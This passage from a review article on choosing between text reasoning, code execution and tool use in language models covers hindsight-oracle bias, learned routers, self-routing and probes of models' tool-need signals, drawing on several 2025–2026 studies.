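| Game 24 (making 24 from given numbers) | 23 | 5 | 69 | 82 |
| Path planning | 44 | 71 | 61 | 59 |
| BoxLift (planning how to lift boxes) | 57 | 30 | 56 | 86 |
| BoxNet (robot planning) | 30 | 37 | 60 | 64 |
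| Blocksworld (rearranging blocks) | 52 | 40 | 72 | 78 |

*Success rates in per cent, as Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues reported them.*

On Game 24, BoxLift and Blocksworld, GPT-4o did better with text and o1-preview did better with code. A list of which problems need code therefore applies only to the model whose results it is based on.

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues give three reasons why code can be the worse method. Some programs are hard to write correctly, and one of GPT-4o's programs for BoxLift got stuck in an infinite loop. Writing in code can also restrict a model's reasoning, which is how they explain the result on dates. Finally, some programs contain no useful computation. In Game 24, a good program searches through the possible equations, but models often wrote one that only checked a few guesses they had already made. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on this. GPT-4o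 solved 5% of the Game 24 problems when simply told to use code, and 88% with a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. So "code" in such a comparison can cover several methods with very different success rates.

The study is best known for a case of inverse scaling, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. Three OpenAI models had a code interpreter and could decide when to use it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini wrote code for even slightly complicated multiplications and got every answer right. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and large numbers correctly with code, but it often used text for medium-sized numbers and made mistakes. In Game 24, GPT-4o always used text and solved 18% of the problems, while GPT-4o-mini mostly wrote code and solved 62%.

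GPT-4o scored 100% in multiplication when told to use code, so its lower score when left to choose came from choosing text too often. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That is plausible, but a habit of answering in text, learned in training, would lead to the same choices. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to ask the model to predict whether it will succeed.

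These scores give a rough estimate of how much choosing the right method could help. Averaged over the 14 tasks, GPT-4o scored 65% with text and 67% with code. Using the better method on each task would have raised the average to 74%. Luck accounts for little of this gain, since each score comes from more than 300 trials. Achieving it requires only a rule for each type of task, with no judgement about individual problems.

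### Practice with code, and what execution adds

Access to code may do little for a model that doesn't know how to use it. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) compared four ordinary models with four related reasoning models, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1. The ordinary models could alternate between words and Python for up to ten turns. In one version, they received only instructions. In another, they first attempted five practice problems for each task, and the researchers added to the prompt the two solutions that helped most on the other practice problems.

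| Task | Words only | Code allowed | Code allowed, with two examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Typos (correcting spelling) | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
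| Average of all eight tasks | 46.6 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

*Mean scores of four pairs of models on five of the eight tasks, from Zhang, Colas and colleagues.*

Code without examples raised the average by less than two points and lowered the score on four of the eight tasks. Code with examples raised the average by 20 points. Worked examples in words raised DeepSeek V3's average only from 44.7% to 50.1%, while examples with code raised it to 70.1%. A model's chance of success with code can therefore change a lot after five practice problems, and earlier measurements of it then no longer apply.

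The comparison with reasoning models is less clear. The reasoning models received neither code nor examples, and one comparison paired Gemini 2.0 Flash with a reasoning model from a later generation. The reasoning models also stayed 23 points ahead on AIME. The models with code could choose not to use it. Gemini 2.0 Flash relied mostly on code for about 80% of the logic puzzles but rarely wrote code for reading comprehension, so part of the gain may have come from mixing methods.

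Switching from text to executed code changes both the form in which the model works out the solution and whether the model or a computer carries out the steps. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes by adding a third condition, in which the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text without running it. They used 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through graphs. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, attempted each problem three times under each condition.

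| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.21% |
| Writing a program and working through it in text | 17.37% |
| Writing a program and running it in Python | 48.84% |

*Accuracy averaged over six models, as Tong, Feng and colleagues reported it.*

On these tasks, writing the reasoning as code and running it scored 31.6 points higher than reasoning in words. Writing it as code without running it scored only 0.15 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so nearly all of the advantage came from running the code.

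Tong and colleagues also compared running a program in Python with having the model work through the same program itself. Python succeeded where the model failed in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61%. Python was therefore more than 31 points more accurate on average, but choosing the right method every time would raise accuracy only from 48.84%, the result of always using Python, to 50.45%. A large average difference between methods is a reason to use the better one everywhere. Choosing per problem helps only if the worse method succeeds often enough where the better one fails. The result may not extend to tasks such as the questions about dates, because Tong and colleagues chose problems that Python can solve reliably.

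### How hindsight turns luck into skill

Many papers estimate the value of choosing from a single run of each method. They use a hindsight oracle, an imagined chooser that gets credit for a problem if any method happened to solve it. If the runs are independent, the oracle's expected score on problem x is

H(x) = 1 − ∏ [1 − p_s(x)],

where the product runs over all the methods. Teng-Ruei Chen's *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) distinguishes this quantity from the highest success probability of any single method, which is the most that a chooser who commits in advance can reach.

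In the earlier example, text succeeds 70% of the time and code 85%. The best strategy is to always choose code, which gives 85%. The oracle scores 1 − 0.30 × 0.15, or 95.5%. The additional 10.5 points come from runs in which code fails and text succeeds. Someone who runs both methods and can check the answers gets 95.5%, but a model that has to pick one method beforehand cannot, because nothing about the problem indicates which code runs will fail.

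The effect grows with the number of methods. Chen calculates that with ten methods that each succeed 10% of the time on every problem, the oracle scores 65%, even though no method is a better choice than another. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), an oracle choosing from a pool of models removed an average of 66.1% of the best single model's errors with one attempt and 82.4% with ten. The ten-attempt oracle scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Ten random guesses at such a question include the right answer 94% of the time.

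This error predates language models. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown criticised the usual way of measuring the virtual best solver, which was to run each algorithm once and keep the best result. They argued that this overstates performance whenever one of the algorithms makes random choices. A language model at a temperature above 0 makes a random choice at every token.

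Hindsight can make a chooser look more efficient as well as more accurate. *DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B three settings with different prompts, temperatures and length limits. An oracle that picked the shortest correct answer to each problem beat the best fixed setting by 7.2% on average over eight benchmarks. Since answer length also varies from run to run, such an oracle picks up answers that were short or correct by chance.

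Repeating each method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose two methods both succeed 50% of the time on every problem, and a researcher records the higher of the two observed success rates for each problem.

| Runs per method | Average credited success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 62.3% |
| 10 | 58.8% |
| 30 | 55.1% |

*The apparent value of choosing between two methods that are equally good on every problem. The true value of R is 50%.*

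With one run per method, the estimate of R equals the hindsight oracle. Even with 30 runs, the estimate is 5 points too high, so the 1.27-point gain that Chen measured with 30 runs is probably partly due to luck too. That gain should be overstated by much less than 5 points, because the two Nemotron models solved most of the problems in every run.

A better estimate uses some of the runs to choose a method for each problem and the remaining runs to score it. In the table's example this gives 50% on average, however few runs there are. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applies the idea to a related choice, how many answers a small model should draw before taking a majority vote. With 64 answers per problem, choosing the best number for each problem appeared to gain 14 points over a single answer for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model. In a version limited to 32 votes, choosing the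 number on one half of the answers and scoring it on the other lowered this best-case accuracy by 2.2 and 2.6 points. After a further check, the paper estimates the real gain at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

Splitting the runs instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. Suppose text solves a problem 70% of the time and code solves it 85% of the time. With one run to choose a method and one to score it, a researcher who breaks ties with a coin flip would pick code only 57.5% of the time. The expected score is then 78.6%, below the true 85%. On average, R lies between the two estimates, so they are useful together.

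### Four prompts for logic puzzles

The experiment in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* shows how much the interpretation of an oracle can matter. The researchers wrote four prompts, each asking for a different way of reasoning, such as making a supposition and testing its consequences. They tested the prompts on TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 puzzles about working out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored between 45.1% and 49.0% depending on the prompt, while the oracle scored 82.9%. The researchers took this gap as evidence that choosing the best strategy for each puzzle would greatly improve results.

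Luck could produce a gap of this size. If every puzzle were equally hard and the four prompts were four independent tries, each with about a 47% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.53⁴, or 92%, of the puzzles. The actual oracle scored lower, possibly because the puzzles are not equally hard. Suppose that Phi-4 cannot solve 13% of them and has a 54% chance of solving each of the others, whichever prompt it receives. Every prompt then scores 47% and the oracle scores 83%, which matches the published result almost exactly even though the strategy makes no difference to any puzzle.

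This scenario is only one possibility, and some strategies may well suit some puzzles better than others. But lucky guesses are common. A blind guess at a puzzle with three characters has a one in eight chance of being right, and four blind guesses include a right answer 41% of the time. The four prompts also overlapped in practice. In samples of 100 answers per prompt, Phi-4 followed the requested strategy in 99% of cases for one prompt but only 55% for another. The researchers note that Phi-4 did no better when free to reason as it liked, and conclude that it couldn't select the best strategy. But if the strategies were equally good on each puzzle, there was no best strategy to select.

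The same four strategies gave a different result with Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house. Each prompt scored between 31.0% and 32.0%, and the oracle scored only 36.4%. If the puzzles had been equally hard and the four tries independent, the oracle would have scored 78%. Puzzle size almost entirely determined the results, since every prompt solved at least 90% of the small puzzles and at most 9% of the large ones. Choosing among these prompts could add at most about 4 points to the best prompt's score, even if none of the oracle's lead were luck. A small oracle gap is good evidence that choosing has little to offer, but a large gap can occur whether choosing would help a great deal or not at all.

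### Counting only successes that repeat

Running everything a second time is one way to remove luck. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) studied routes through a model's layers, the successive stages of computation that produce each token. A route may skip some layers or pass through others twice. For each question, a hindsight oracle could pick the standard route or any of ten alternatives. The researchers then drew a second, independent answer from every route and credited a route only if both answers were right.

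They applied this to versions of two small models, OLMo-3 7B and SmolLM3 3B, saved at different stages of training. Before post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the oracle's score fell by 16 to 26 points in the second draw. After post-training, when the models' answers varied less, it fell by 4 to 10 points. The oracle's remaining lead over the standard route was 18 to 24 points for OLMo-3 and 6 to 19 for SmolLM3.

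Štefánik and colleagues call this test conservative because it penalises a good method for occasional failures. A chooser who rightly picks a method that succeeds 80% of the time would score 80%, but the test counts only the 64% of cases where the method gets both answers right.

The test is less conservative when there are several methods, since any of them may succeed twice by luck. If each of the four TruthQuest prompts had a 47% chance on every puzzle, 63% of the puzzles would still pass the double draw. In the example with text at 70% and code at 85%, the double draw gives 85.8%, slightly above what the best possible choice can achieve. With eleven methods, some of the lead that remained for OLMo-3 and SmolLM3 may therefore still be due to luck, particularly early in training. The same two draws can give a safer estimate if the researcher picks a method that succeeded in the first draw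 and counts only whether it succeeds in the second.

Štefánik and colleagues also compared immediate answers with chain of thought in seven finished models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chain of thought did better in five of them, but in Ministral-3 8B it scored 55.4%, against 61.8% for immediate answers. An oracle choosing among an immediate answer, chain of thought and one alternative route averaged 81.6% over the seven models, compared with 69.2% for chain of thought alone. This oracle used a single draw, so its 12-point lead can be doubted for the same reason as the TruthQuest result.

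### Running the same prompt again

The simplest control is to give one method as many runs as the oracle had methods. For TruthQuest, a researcher would run Phi-4 four times on each puzzle with the same prompt and record the share of puzzles it solved at least once. If that share were about 83%, using four different strategies would have added nothing to the oracle's score. If it were 60%, differences between the strategies would probably explain much of the gap. The test would take 9,600 runs of a fairly small model.

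Chen ran this control on the 500 mathematics problems. Calling each of the three models once solved 97.99% of the problems at least once, and so did calling Nemotron Nano three times. Using different models therefore added nothing over repeating Nano. Even with 30 runs, though, the weaker Llama 3.3 70B solved only 91.0% of the problems at least once, while Nano averaged 96.1% with a single run.

For two methods, the control can also measure how different they are. Let their success probabilities on a problem be p and q. One run of each gives at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Two runs of the same method give 1 − (1 − p)² or 1 − (1 − q)². Subtracting the average of these two from the mixed result leaves

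(p − q)²/2.

This is zero only if both methods are equally good on the problem. Its average over all problems is half the mean squared gap between the methods, and a chooser needs to predict that gap. Two independent runs of each method per problem are enough to estimate this average if there are many problems.

For example, one run each of Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super solved 97.70% of the problems at least once, while two runs of Nano solved 97.54% and two runs of Super solved 97.27%. The mixed pair is 0.295 points above the average of the other two, so the root-mean-square gap between the models' success rates on the same problem is about 7.7 points. Choosing the better model for each problem can beat the average of the two by at most half of this gap, or just under 4 points. Both models average 96.1%, so that is also nearly the most it can gain over always using the better model. Chen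 estimates this gain at 1.05 points from all 30 runs.

The formula can give a positive result even if one method is better on every problem. If text is 70% accurate and code is 85% accurate on every problem, the excess is 1.1 points, although always using code is the best policy. The researcher therefore has to compare any apparent gain with F, the accuracy of the best fixed method, before attributing it to the choice of method.

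## Letting the model choose its own method

In self-routing, the model reads the problem and picks a method before it starts solving. One way to grade its choices is to compare its score with F, the accuracy of the best fixed method. Another is to compare it with the score expected if the same mix of choices were assigned to problems at random. Suppose a model scores A without a tool and B when it must use one, and it chooses the tool on a share r of the problems. Random choices at the same rate would score (1 − r)·A + r·B on average. A model that only matches this average is not fitting its choices to the problems, even if its mix happens to suit the test.

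### Six methods on ten benchmarks

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 761 tasks from ten benchmarks. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B each used every method once on every task, for a total of about 18,000 runs. Four of the methods gave the model web search and a Python interpreter.

| Method | Tools | Tokens | HumanEval (programming) | GAIA (web research) | Natural Questions (facts) |
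|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: answer freely | no | 1.0 | 85 | 28 | 37 |
| Chain of thought: reason step by step first | no | 1.1 | 70 | 40 | 26 |
| ReCode: write a program, fill in its parts, run it | yes | 2.8 | 95 | 38 | 35 |
| ReAct: alternate reasoning and tool calls | yes | 4.0 | 86 | 72 | 27 |
| Plan-Execute: write a plan, then follow it | yes | 6.9 | 35 | 68 | 27 |
| Reflection: answer, criticise, revise | yes | 9.4 | 85 | 58 | 29 |

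*GPT-5's success rates in per cent on three of the ten benchmarks, with token use as a multiple of direct answering, from Zhou and colleagues.*

The large gains came where the model lacked a fact. When a GAIA question required the name of the character a certain Polish actor played in the series *Magda M.*, GPT-5 made up a first name without tools but found the right one with ReAct after seven tool calls. On Natural Questions, all five of the more elaborate methods did worse than a direct answer. The prompt for a direct answer doesn't prescribe how to reason, but GPT-5 may still reason internally before it answers.

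Some of the differences probably come from the software around the methods. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, Qwen3-Max scored 83% with direct answers and 10% with Reflection. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program often failed to find a valid answer in the output. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82% with direct answers to 12% with ReAct, which is hard to explain by worse reasoning alone. Avoiding a method with faulty software still raises the score, but a model can't predict the fault from a description of the method.

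### What the learned router gained

Zhou and colleagues also built a router, a small program that reads each task and picks a method for a particular model. A separate model converted the text of each task into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. The researchers added 22 simple features, including text length and benchmark name, then fitted a linear classifier for each model on 532 of the tasks and tested it on the other 229. For self-routing, they asked each model to choose among the six methods for the same 229 tasks, with no training.

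| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-30B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.3 | 55.5 | 49.8 | 24.9 | 47.6 |
| Best fixed method | 62.4 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 32.8 | 50.3 |
| Learned router | 64.2 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Self-routing | 60.3 or 67.1 | 56.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 46.7 or 48.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent on 229 held-out tasks, from Zhou and colleagues, who give two figures for GPT-5's self-routing.*

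The router beat the best fixed method by 2.8 points on average, or about 26 of the four models' 916 combined results. Half of this gain came from Gemini 3 Flash and none from Qwen3-30B. A router that used only the 22 simple features averaged 52.1%, so reading the content of the task added about one point. Most of the gain therefore required only knowing what type of task each problem was, without judging problems individually.

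A simple list of which method to use on each benchmark might have done better than the router. Based on the published success rates, a list chosen with hindsight would average about 58% over all 761 tasks, compared with about 50% for the best fixed methods. The 58% is slightly inflated because the list is scored on the same runs used to choose it, but many of the differences between methods are far too large to be luck.

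The router may have gained so little because of how the researchers labelled its training tasks. They labelled each task with the method that used the least compute among those that had succeeded on it. On HumanEval, Qwen3-30B succeeded 18% of the time with direct answers, 64% with chain of thought and 96% with ReCode. Most of these problems were therefore labelled with direct answers or chain of thought, and a classifier that imitates such labels will tend to pick methods that often fail. The router sent only 6.6% of Qwen3-30B's held-out tasks to ReCode, although HumanEval alone made up 13% of them. Labelling tasks with each method's chance of success would have avoided this problem.

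Zhou and colleagues report that perfect choices of method would beat the best fixed method by 17.1 points on average, but the gaps they list for the four models average 19.3. Both figures include an unknown amount of luck, because they come from an oracle that chooses after seeing the results of a single run of each method.

### How well the four models chose

Zhou and colleagues report two different self-routing scores for GPT-5. In the main text they give 67.1%, which is higher than the router's 64.2% and contradicts their statement that self-routing trailed the router for every model. In the full table of results they give 60.3%, which is below the router's score and identical to GPT-5's score with direct answers.

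The figures may come from two different experiments. One chart in the paper shows GPT-5 choosing a direct answer every time. If so, self-routing would have to score the same as direct answering. A table shows it choosing a direct answer only 65.1% of the time, which would fit the higher score. The 67.1% also can't be a share of 229 tasks, although 153 successes in 228 would produce it. Until the researchers settle which experiment counts, readers can't tell from the study whether GPT-5 chose better than a trained router or made no real choice.

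The figures for the other models are consistent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.3 points higher than with the best fixed method, a difference of only three tasks. Qwen3-30B scored slightly higher than when it answered directly, although the paper's text reports a decline. It was still five points below its best fixed method. Qwen3-Max scored 7.4 points lower than when it answered directly.

The two Qwen models chose methods with tools far more often than their routers did. Qwen3-Max chose them for 68% of the tasks, against 21% for its router, and Qwen3-30B for 54%, against 27%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to this bias, which appeared even on general knowledge questions. The bias can't be the whole explanation, because ReAct, which uses tools, was the best fixed method for Qwen3-Max. Judging by each method's average over all 761 tasks, assigning methods at random in the same proportions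 as Qwen3-Max chose them would have scored about 48%. Its actual choices scored 42.4%, so it seems to have matched methods to tasks worse than chance would, although a difference of about 12 tasks could be partly luck.

One possible reason is that Qwen3-Max chose by the general reputation of each method. It picked ReCode for 22% of the tasks, and writing code sounds sensible for competition mathematics. But Qwen3-Max solved 58.3% of the AIME problems with direct answers and only 1.7% with ReCode. If it sent all 18 or so held-out AIME problems to ReCode, that alone would have lost about ten tasks. The router had learned from Qwen3-Max's record with each method, but Qwen3-Max had to choose without it. A fairer test of self-routing would give the model its past results first.

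### Choices that beat chance

Results on web search are more favourable to self-routing. Wu and colleagues tested seven models without search, with compulsory search, and with the model free to choose whether to search, so the formula for random choices applies directly.

| Model and task | No search | Always search | Model chooses (share searched) | Same share at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, describing entities | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 |
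| GPT-OSS-120B, users' factual questions | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, describing entities | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, users' factual questions | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 (44%) | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.5, users' factual questions | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, short factual questions from BFCL | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.61 |

*Scores from Wu and colleagues. The last column applies the formula for random choices to their figures.*

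GPT-OSS-120B gained 15 points when it searched every time and 11 when it chose whether to search, with less than a third of the searches. On the users' questions, compulsory search lowered its score, and it did better by choosing than with either fixed method. GPT-5.5, the newest model in any of these studies, lost eight points on the BFCL questions when it had to search and none when it could decide. Differences of one or two hundredths could be noise, but the larger ones suggest that these models' choices depend on the problem.

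Wu and colleagues nevertheless call models unreliable judges of when a tool helps, because the models' scores stay well below the hindsight ceiling. That ceiling includes lucky runs, a problem that the comparison with random choices avoids. GPT-OSS-120B looks better than Mistral Small in that comparison.

### Overuse and underuse

The same models can use tools too little or too much, depending on the task. On the entity descriptions, Mistral Small never searched, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B always searched. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of a set of multiplication problems unaided, yet called a calculator on 66% of them. It did respond to difficulty, since it called the calculator every time for squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, where it scored 81% unaided.

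Other models hardly respond to difficulty. When Zeng and colleagues split GSM8K into easier and harder problems, GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per problem on the easier group and 0.20 on the harder one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made more calls per problem on the easier group (0.44) than on the harder one (0.33).

In another test, Zeng and colleagues ran each problem 1,024 times without tools and eight times with them, on a mixture of school and competition mathematics. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it solved alone less than 20% of the time. Having tools also lowered its accuracy on problems it solved alone more than about 80% of the time. Chance could have produced such a drop in the eight-run split, but it doesn't explain this one, because 1,024 runs sort the problems much more accurately.

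Models also call irrelevant tools. When Zeng and colleagues offered only tools unrelated to the question, the leading models correctly called none in 80.2% of cases on average, and the open models in 62.5%. Models may also call a tool without using its result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can call image-processing tools while answering questions about an image. Many runs included calls whose results had no effect on the answer, and most of the gain in accuracy came from a minority of runs in which the model used tools well. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on its tools.

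Telling models to be more selective about using tools has worked badly so far. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. The tasks ranged from those most models could solve alone, such as naming the capital of France, to those nearly impossible without a tool, such as looking up an invented event. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking the models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of just 0.06 per task.

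A stronger prompt, which described tools as expensive, cut tool calls by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 on the hard ones, so the models skipped many calls they needed. Sun and colleagues also had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. With Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

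Stating a price didn't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues gave models a total budget, the price of each search and the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches remained, none kept to the budget.

### When a model needs a tool

Counting how often a model overuses or underuses a tool requires defining when it needs one. Cheng and colleagues run the model on each problem ten times without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, and count the problem as needing a tool if the model fails even once. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it in a single run at temperature 0.

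They applied this to Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The arithmetic set had 4,000 problems, ranging from sums such as 21 + 59 to adding and subtracting up to 39 numbers, with a calculator as the tool. The factual set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, with web search as the tool. The mismatch rates given earlier, which reached 54.0% on arithmetic and 41.8% on factual questions, come from this comparison.

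Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, these figures were 15.0% and 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed needed calls more often than it made unnecessary ones, so a single tendency to call too much or too little can't explain the results.

The mismatch rate is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how often a model needs a tool. If Qwen3-8B had never called the calculator, its mismatch rate on arithmetic would have been 14.5% instead of 41.7%. Never calling the tool would have lowered the rate in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. But it would have been a bad policy wherever the tool works and a wrong answer matters, and the rate doesn't reflect this because it counts unnecessary calls and missed calls equally. It is more informative to compare how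 often a model calls the tool when it needs it and when it doesn't.

| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Factual, tool needed | Factual, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 45 | 32 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 15 | 40 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 14 | 43 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | 31 | 26 | 17 |

*How often each model called the tool, in per cent, calculated from the counts in Cheng and colleagues.*

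In seven of the eight comparisons, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, sometimes twice as often. The exception is Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, which called the calculator more often on problems it could solve alone. A call from one of these small models is therefore usually only a weak sign that it needs the tool.

The ten-run test is also strict. A model that solves a problem 93% of the time will pass all ten runs with probability 0.93^10, or 48%, so about half of such problems are labeled as needing a tool. The tool could raise the success rate on these problems by at most seven percentage points, which may not justify a call. Even a problem with a 99% success rate has almost a 10% chance of being labeled this way.

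The measured share of problems needing a tool depends more on the number of runs than on the temperature. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues find that the arithmetic share, averaged over the four models, rises from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. For factual questions, it rises from 22.5% to 28.2% and 31.4%. Changing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the arithmetic share by 3.4 points and the factual share by less than one. They do not recalculate the mismatch rates for these settings.

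A more serious weakness is that the label doesn't take into account whether the tool would help. Llama 3.2 3B didn't use the calculator on 1,559 arithmetic problems labeled as needing it. But when Wu and colleagues forced the same model to use a calculator, its score fell from 17% to 0% on multiplication and from 18% to 2% on word problems with large numbers. The two studies used different software, so the model may have used the calculator better in one than in the other. If it used the calculator equally badly in both, many of its decisions not to use it were right.

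### Recognising a need and acting on it

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the source of the mismatch in the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and later layers use. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from the activations. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool, according to the ten-run label, and another to predict whether the model would call it. They tried every layer at each of the last 20 tokens of the question and held back 30% of the problems for testing.

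They scored the probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The need probe exceeded 0.4 in many middle and late layers of most of the models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on the factual questions. The call probe did well almost everywhere, so a probe can use the activations to predict whether the model will make a call before the model writes anything.

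The researchers then read the need probe at the last token and last layer, and sorted the problems by whether the probe was right and whether the model's action agreed with it. In the two models for which they show this, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the action went against it in most of the mismatches. Many occurred when the probe's prediction was close to certain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

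The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is better than for the first. The need probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples, but the model was not trained to make its calls match those labels. Any probe that predicts the labels fairly well will be right in most of the cases where the model acts wrongly, and the method will then attribute the error to the action. The probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict need. On arithmetic, this information may be little more than the length and type of the expression, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that such visible signs of difficulty make need easier to read there. Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 from similar probes and also conclude that models already know when they need tools, but their hard tasks often have visible signs of difficulty too.

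Each of the two probes is a direction in activation space, along which need or the likelihood of a call increases. If need drove the call, the two directions should be similar. At the last token and in the late layers, which determine what the model writes next, they were almost perpendicular. This fits the idea of a gap, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the result mostly confirms the weak link already visible in the models' behaviour.

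The probes showed the same pattern in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40% on the factual questions, and the two directions were again nearly perpendicular at the end. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the 70B model's calls mismatched its needs, so the larger model may still have made better choices.

Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool gave worse results than the probes. In another appendix, the researchers had each model answer "yes" or "no" to that question before solving the problem. The answers had a correlation of at most 0.23 with actual need. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every factual question and then made no calls. On arithmetic, three of the models acted against their stated answer in fewer than 6% of cases, so they could follow a decision once they had written it down. But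 being asked first changed their decision to call or not on 18% to 49% of the problems, so such a test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it simply receives the problem.

### Switching without instructions

Models can also change how they reason in ordinary text, without a tool. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a list of 3 to 16 variables, along with each variable's value (0 or 1) and the outcome in a series of trials. Exactly two of the variables determined the outcome by a stated logical rule, and the model had to find them. It could test one pair at a time against all the trials, which the researchers call permutation, or go through the trials and strike out every pair that each one ruled out, which they call elimination.

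The number of pairs rises from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen. DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew. More trials moved them towards testing pairs, but this effect was weaker. Nobody told the models to switch, and according to Hu and colleagues, their training had not explicitly rewarded them for saving computation.

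The switch also depended on the rule. Under an AND rule, the outcome is 1 only if both variables are 1, so a single trial with that outcome removes every variable that was 0. Under XOR, the outcome is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. A trial then usually rules out some pairs without removing any variable completely, so the remaining possibilities are harder to track. The DeepSeek models used elimination less often for XOR and its opposite, XNOR, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all.

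Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sensible balance between effort and benefit. The pattern fits that interpretation, but they did not compare the accuracy of the two strategies on the same puzzles, so switching may not have helped. Another model, Kimi K2, labelled the strategies and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test examples. The number of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Still, these models did change their approach with the structure of the problem, which a fixed habit would not produce.

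A change of approach can also be a mistake. *The Imitation Game* (2026) tested a model on competitive programming problems that it was supposed to solve by reasoning directly to the answer. As the problems became harder, the model increasingly fell back on familiar patterns of code, which the study describes as choosing the wrong strategy. When the problems were rewritten as stories, the share of answers containing code stayed below 1% at every level of difficulty. The model's choice of method therefore depended heavily on how the problem was worded.

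## Asking the model how likely it is to succeed

When a model picks the wrong method, it may have misjudged its chances of success, or judged them well but not acted accordingly. To tell these apart, researchers ask the model how likely it is to succeed and compare its answer with its actual results.

### Before, during and after the attempt

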